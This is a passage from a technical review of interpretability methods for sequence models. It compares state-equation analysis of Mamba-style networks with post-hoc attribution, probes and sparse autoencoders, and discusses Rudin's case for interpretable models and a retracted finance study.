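One of these harder problems is to follow a chain of links through a list and determine whether it reaches a given point. Merrill and colleagues trained several networks on examples with up to 100 points, and all of them did well at that size. With up to 300 points, only the nonlinear recurrent network remained nearly perfect, while Mamba, DeltaNet, the related linear network RWKV-7 and a transformer became much less accurate. On a second task, multiplying long series of small matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did about as well as the nonlinear network, and Mamba did much worse. Much of Mamba's disadvantage thus comes from its diagonal matrices, and a less restricted linear equation can remove that part without giving up fast parallel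 training.

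## Comparison with explanations produced after training

A post-hoc method relates a trained network's outputs to its inputs, or its hidden state to something a person can name, without changing the network. It doesn't need a readable state equation, so it works on transformers and LSTMs as well as on state-space models. It can also cover every layer of a deep network at once.

### From gradients to sparse autoencoders

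Attribution methods score each input in a sequence for its effect on one output. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Gradient × input multiplies this rate by the input to get a contribution. Because the gradient describes only the response to small changes, integrated gradients averages it along a path from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual input. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the output at the baseline and the output at the actual input.

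Occlusion replaces one input with the baseline and records how much the output changes. It can miss redundant inputs. If either of two warning signals is enough to raise an alarm, removing just one doesn't change the output, so both score zero. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by adding the inputs to the baseline one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all possible orders. Each warning signal then gets half the credit. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) that the computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so SHAP and related methods rely on approximations.

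Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output value backwards through the network, keeping the total the same at every layer. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted it to Mamba in *MambaLRP*. They found three places in a Mamba block where gradient × input, the simplest version of LRP, changes the total. One is the gate that multiplies the output of the state equation. Suppose that output and the gate both equal the input, and the input is 3. Their product is 9, but its gradient is 6, so gradient × input gives 18. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which restores the 9. At the other two places, it treats the multiplier in the activation function and all the input-dependent parameters of the state equation as constants. A single backward pass then gives the relevance scores.

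A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the hidden state. Its success shows that the state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe can read a memory that never affects the output because its readout weight is zero. Probes can also succeed on a model with the wrong dynamics. Zang and colleagues decoded a nerve cell's sodium gate from models that had its rate of change badly wrong.

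A probe can only look for properties that the researcher has thought of. Sparse autoencoders search for unknown ones. They re-describe each activity vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

s = TopK(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·s + c

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each entry of s, called a feature, and try to name it. The preference for few active features also selects a set of coordinates, which the observation equation of a state-space model does not determine. This preference is a convention and doesn't prove that the network computes in those coordinates.

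Researchers used sparse autoencoders on transformers before applying them to Mamba. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of similar size. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a dictionary of 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, and acknowledged that this difference could affect the comparison. *WriteSAE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the recurrent state itself.

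Researchers can test feature attributions by changing the features and watching the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features. In the linear version of the test, SHAP and the gradient methods gave the same results, and their scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the strength of the effects. Their scores did not predict the direction of the effects (correlation −0.05), but a linear probe's weights did so moderately well (0.41). In the nonlinear version, no method predicted the direction reliably.

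### One memory, one sequence

The memory with the factor 0.9 shows what an equation adds to an attribution. Let it start at zero, read 20 inputs and output its final state:

x(t) = 0.9·x(t−1) + u(t)

The first input passes through 19 further updates, so its weight in the output is 0.9¹⁹, or 0.135. The last input has a weight of 1. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and relevance propagation all give the same contributions. If every input is 1, the contributions add up to 8.78, the output.

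The scores are exact for this sequence, but the state equation is needed to show that the same weights apply to every other sequence of 20 inputs. The equation also covers other lengths. For example, after 40 inputs, the first input has a weight of 0.016. The equation also proves that the state can never exceed 10 if all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, which no number of scored examples could prove.

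Now let the factor depend on the input, which again lies between 0 and 1:

x(t) = (1 − 0.1·u(t))·x(t−1) + u(t)

An input of 1 still multiplies the old state by 0.9, but an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. On a sequence of 20 ones, this memory goes through exactly the same states as the first one and again ends at 8.78. The attribution methods no longer agree, however:

| Method | First input | Last input | Sum of all 20 |
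|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, occlusion | 0.135 | 0.135 | 2.70 |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | 0.439 | 0.439 | 8.78 |
| Relevance propagation with a constant factor | 0.135 | 1 | 8.78 |

The state equation explains the disagreement. For inputs of 0 and 1, its solution is

x = 10·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

where n is the number of ones, wherever they occur in the sequence. The order of the inputs has no effect at all, yet relevance propagation makes the last one look more than seven times as important as the first. Removing any single 1 lowers the output by 0.135. In the memory with the fixed factor, removing the last input lowers it by 1.

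The hidden-attention weights and the influence score of Mabrok and Zafari depend only on the factors that occurred, so they are also the same for both memories on this sequence.

All the numbers in the table are correct. The 0.135 is the effect of removing one input, 0.439 is an equal share of the total, and 1 is the last term in the sum that the memory computed. A user who doesn't know which of these a score represents can easily draw the wrong conclusion. For example, removing any ten of the ones lowers the output by 2.27. Adding up ten scores gives a predicted drop of 1.35 using the first row of the table and 4.39 using the second. Using the third row gives the correct 2.27 for the first ten inputs but 6.51 for the last ten.

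*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. Its first condition, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of those interventions. The paper finds that gradient methods violate agreement because a user's changes are usually larger than the tiny ones a gradient describes. Perturbation methods violate the second condition, validity, because their baseline is unlike the model's training data.

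### What MambaLRP adds on real models

Treating the state equation's parameters as constants misled us about the small memory, but it works well in practice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance rankings by replacing inputs in order, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measuring how much the effects on the output differed. A larger difference means a better ranking.

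| Method | Film reviews, Mamba with 130 million parameters | Images, vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 1.19 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| MambaLRP without constant parameters in the state equation | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The last row shows that this change matters most. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the plain gradient scores as noisy, and a gradient can pick up noise as it passes through the step size and both projections in every layer. The test measures only whether the scores rank the inputs correctly, so MambaLRP can be the best available method for ranking tokens and still give the wrong size for the effect of removing one.

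The method can reveal things about a whole model that the state equation of a single layer cannot. For one image, it showed that a Chinese watermark had influenced the classification. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey in a long text and checked whether the most relevant tokens were at the passkey's position. They point out that a model can answer correctly while relying on irrelevant text, which an accuracy test alone would miss.

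Stefani and colleagues compared maps from MambaLRP and other methods with recordings of where people looked in chest X-rays and pictures of birds and faces. For natural images, Mamba's maps covered nearly the same areas as human gaze, but the intensities of the two had almost no linear correlation. Agreement with human gaze makes a map more intuitive but doesn't test its faithfulness, because a network may classify a bird correctly from parts of the picture that people ignore.

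### Attribution on time series

Attributions are harder to check on time series because a person can't easily see whether a highlighted region makes sense. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, therefore created 70 datasets in which they knew which parts were informative. Each series had 50 features over 50 time steps, and they made some of these values informative by adding a constant for one class and subtracting it for the other. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer models to more than 95% accuracy and applied gradient and perturbation methods to them.

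The attribution methods often found the right time steps but marked almost every feature at those steps as important. For the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring inputs lowered accuracy about as much as masking random ones. The results depended more on the type of network than on the attribution method. Ismail and colleagues improved the maps considerably by scoring each time step first, then the features within the important steps. They acknowledge that their benchmark cannot fully distinguish a bad explanation from a network that ignores some of the informative cells.

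*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) removes that doubt by using models with known equations. Each model reads two successive values of a series. The first model uses only the second value, and the second uses both. In the third model, the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first, say half of it, and the model includes a term such as

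0.5·(x₂ − 0.5·x₁)

which is zero on all the data. The correct score for x₁, by the paper's criterion, is zero in the first and third models. ShapTime, a Shapley method for time series, gave it 1.27 in the first model, which ignores x₁ completely. All eight methods in the test gave it a nonzero score in the third.

The result for the third model is open to dispute. The model matches the first model's outputs on real data, so a user interested only in such data can ignore x₁. But the gradient correctly indicates that changing x₁ alone would change the output. A user who expects a faulty sensor or plans an intervention needs to know this. The equation shows both facts, whereas a single score must omit one.

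More recent benchmarks give better results for some methods. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on models that recommend films or predict whether someone will keep watching a short video. They masked groups of past interactions and correlated each group's importance score with the model's confidence after masking, so −1 is a perfect result. Integrated gradients on a convolutional network scored between −0.91 and −0.97 on three datasets. Attention weights were unreliable. In a plain transformer, they scored −0.95 on films but +0.93 on short videos, where masking the interactions with the most attention left the model more confident than masking those with the least.

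These correlations are only indirect evidence about the network being explained, because the researchers did the masking in a second network that they had trained to tolerate gaps. The correlations are also averages over all test sequences, which can hide a lot of variation. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attribution on 30 series drawn at random from a collection of 174,685. Attribution clearly beat a random ranking on average, but in the test that removed inputs, the advantage varied between series by about as much as its mean. Someone who has to justify one forecast would therefore need to test the explanation on that forecast.

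Removing part of a series is another open problem, since replacing a stretch of a heart recording with zeros produces an input unlike the network's training data. *GRAIL* (2026) generates a realistic replacement for the missing part. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.92 with the effects of such replacements, and it beat twelve other methods on every dataset. But the test uses the same kind of replacement that GRAIL uses to compute its scores, which gives GRAIL an advantage.

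Comparisons are difficult because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that don't agree, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. If the test is whether the scores add up to the change in the output, some methods pass by construction. Two rows of the table for the input-dependent memory would pass, although they disagree about the last input. A smooth, readable map can also be wrong, so faithfulness needs a separate test. *NVExplain* (2026) includes one, in addition to reporting that its maps of a weather forecast were much smoother and easier to read than TimeSHAP's, which were fragmented.

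### Rudin's case and the replies to it

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that decisions such as bail or medical treatment should be made with models that are interpretable in themselves. The article has become the standard statement of this view.

Rudin mainly argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched everything the model computes, one could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Even perfect agreement on predictions wouldn't be enough, because the explanation may use different variables from the model. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists fitted a simple model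 to its scores, found that race mattered in their model and concluded that COMPAS used race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

Explanations can also be too incomplete to help. In one of her examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a picture of a dog. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

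Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. On data with meaningful variables, she finds little difference between simple and complex methods. In her work on failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while understanding the results allowed her team to correct the data and improve the predictions much more. A model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries. If people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms contain an error.

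One reply to the first argument is that an explanation can be partial without being wrong. The weight of 0.135 is exactly right for the memory with the fixed factor, although it isn't a copy of the memory. If a user states which interventions an attribution should predict, the attribution's errors can be measured, as in the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. This answers the claim that every explanation must be wrong, but not the warning that people will read more into an explanation than it contains, since few users of a heat map know which interventions it covers.

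Stefani and colleagues dispute the claim about accuracy, arguing that linear models and small decision trees cannot represent the patterns needed to classify images, so complex tasks require black boxes with good post-hoc methods. Rudin had already granted that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but she holds that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. Sequence models provide evidence for both sides. A positive diagonal state equation is easy to read but cannot compute parity, while partly linear networks beat fully nonlinear ones on the SCAN benchmark.

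Rudin also says that no single definition of interpretability fits every field. Still, a Mamba language model doesn't meet her standard despite its linear state equations, because nobody can follow its calculation from the input text to the predicted next word.

TimeSliver allows a more direct comparison, because it has a readable form and its developers tested it against post-hoc methods. Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, designed it so that its output is linear in the contributions of short segments of a time series. A convolution turns each segment k into a vector Q_k. A second vector, Z_k, records how often the values in the segment fall into each of several ranges. The model adds up the products of their entries over all segments:

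P_ij = Σ_k Z_ki·Q_kj

A linear layer then computes the class from P, so its output is exactly a sum of contributions from the segments. The attribution score separates positive from negative terms and rescales them by their largest values, so it differs from these exact contributions. TimeSliver is also linear only in its segments, because the step that sorts values into ranges is nonlinear.

On four artificial datasets with known informative points, TimeSliver scored between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Integrated gradients on a convolutional network scored between 0.36 and 0.73, and the best competing method scored between 0.67 and 0.96. TimeSliver's advantage nearly disappeared on real data. When the researchers retrained networks on only the points each method scored highest, the resulting measure on sleep recordings was 84.0 for TimeSliver and 83.2 for integrated gradients. On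 machine faults, it was 93.9 for TimeSliver and 93.7 for integrated gradients.

TimeSliver's average accuracy on 26 standard datasets was 75.6%, slightly above the 74.3% of the best alternatives. On the audio datasets, its accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 63.3% for the best method. The recommendation benchmark, which has the same first author, also included TimeSliver. Its scores were about as faithful as those of the best post-hoc methods (−0.84 to −0.96), and it matched the convolutional network's accuracy on short videos. But on film recommendations, its ranking quality was 0.37, compared with 0.41 for the convolutional network and 0.43 for the best transformer. TimeSliver had about a tenth as many weights as the convolutional network in that test, which may explain part of the gap.

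These results support Rudin's view that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't inevitable, but also show that it can appear on some tasks. They are weaker evidence that post-hoc methods fail, because integrated gradients did nearly as well on two of the three real datasets.

### A Mamba trained on share prices

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) related Mamba's step size to share prices, but they later withdrew most of their conclusions after running stricter controls. Researchers may be tempted to relate the step size to events in the outside world because it is easy to extract and has a clear role in the state equation.

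The model was a six-layer Mamba with 5.7 million parameters, trained on daily data from 2004 to 2025 for 50 large American companies. Its input was 33 variables over 60 trading days, from which it predicted the return over the next five days. A second output classified the market as rising, falling or moving sideways, and this task contributed a small part of the training loss. A separate statistical model produced the labels for these three regimes from the returns and volatility of the S&P 500, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates, and the market's return above the risk-free rate.

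The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to each layer of the trained model and tried to predict the regime from the resulting features. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three regimes. Features from the last layer scored a perfect 1.00.

The network had two unfair advantages. Some of its inputs were the variables that defined the labels, or close equivalents, and the second output had trained it to predict those same labels. For the controlled version, Roy and colleagues removed three of these inputs and the second output. They also chose the companies using only information available at the time. The perfect score disappeared:

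| Source of the prediction | F1, original regimes | F1, independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the trained Mamba | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Linear classifier on Mamba's hidden state | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Sparse autoencoder on an untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

The trained network's features did worse than a simple classifier on the raw inputs and only slightly better than those of a network with random weights. An untrained network can score above chance because it still passes on information from its inputs. Every method was close to chance on labels from data that the network never received.

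Roy and colleagues also tested the two advantages separately. With either the overlapping inputs or the second output alone, F1 stayed at about 0.40 or below, so the perfect score required both. The original result had passed the standard checks, which used random labels, later test periods and separate tests on financial crises, because the same overlap between inputs and labels was present in every period.

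The claims about the step size also failed. Originally, one layer seemed to detect crises because its average step was 1.450 in falling markets and 1.344 otherwise. Other layers seemed to filter noise or follow trends. In the controlled version, the average steps in all layers and regimes lay between 0.717 and 0.732. In the first layer, the average was 0.725 in falling markets and 0.718 in rising ones. At those steps, a state with a decay rate of 1 keeps 48.4% of its value per day in falling markets and 48.8% in rising ones.

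The difference is statistically detectable, with the regime explaining 6% to 17% of the variation in the average step, depending on the layer. But this variation is too small to affect the memory much, and no layer stood out. Sudden jumps in the step size didn't reveal regime changes either. At the best threshold, 2.4% of the alarms were correct, compared with 2.1% when the alarms were shifted to arbitrary dates.

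A few features of the sparse autoencoder did correlate with outside measures of financial stress, at up to 0.79. Roy and colleagues think these features probably reflect market volatility, which was still among the inputs and rises in the same periods. Switching off the active features in the last layer changed the forecasts far more than switching off random ones, so the features do affect the output. But the model had no skill at predicting returns, so this experiment cannot show that the features help it predict. For the same reason, the study doesn't rule out that a model with forecasting skill would represent market regimes.

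To show that a Mamba model's step size indicates the market regime, researchers need regime labels that come from data the model doesn't receive and that aren't used to train it. The step size should also predict the regime better than the raw inputs do, and better than the step sizes of an untrained network. Researchers should report how much the step size changes in each regime and how this affects the model's memory, since a large dataset can make a negligible difference statistically significant.

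Even a signal that passed these tests would be only a correlation. Showing that the model uses it would require holding the step sizes at their average and checking whether the forecasts get worse in particular regimes. Roy and colleagues switched off features but did not run this test. It matters because Jiang and Zhang's experiments on Mamba-2 found that the heads with unusually large steps were important, but the steps themselves hardly were.

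### Questions for an equation and questions for an attribution

Attribution is better suited to questions about a single decision, such as which heartbeats triggered an alarm. It can trace an input's influence through every layer, and it works on a network already in use if the user has access to the network's gradients or can run it on altered inputs. The user should then remove the highlighted heartbeats, while keeping the recording realistic, and check whether the alarm stops.

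A state equation is better for questions about every possible input, such as how long a memory lasts, whether the state can grow without limit, or what happens on sequences longer than any in the training data. MambaLRP can show that a model used a word from thousands of tokens earlier, but no collection of such examples proves that it will always be able to. The equation or its fixed points may be enough to answer these questions for a small recurrent network, but in a deep Mamba model the equation is enough for only one layer at a time.

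Neither the equation nor an attribution shows what a hidden state means. A probe can show whether the state contains a known quantity, and a sparse autoencoder can suggest quantities that nobody thought to look for. Both methods need controls like those Roy and colleagues introduced, followed by an intervention.

The approaches can also work together. If attribution shows that a distant word affected an answer, the step sizes since that word show which layers could have retained information about it. Changing those step sizes and running the model again would then test whether the information passed through those layers.
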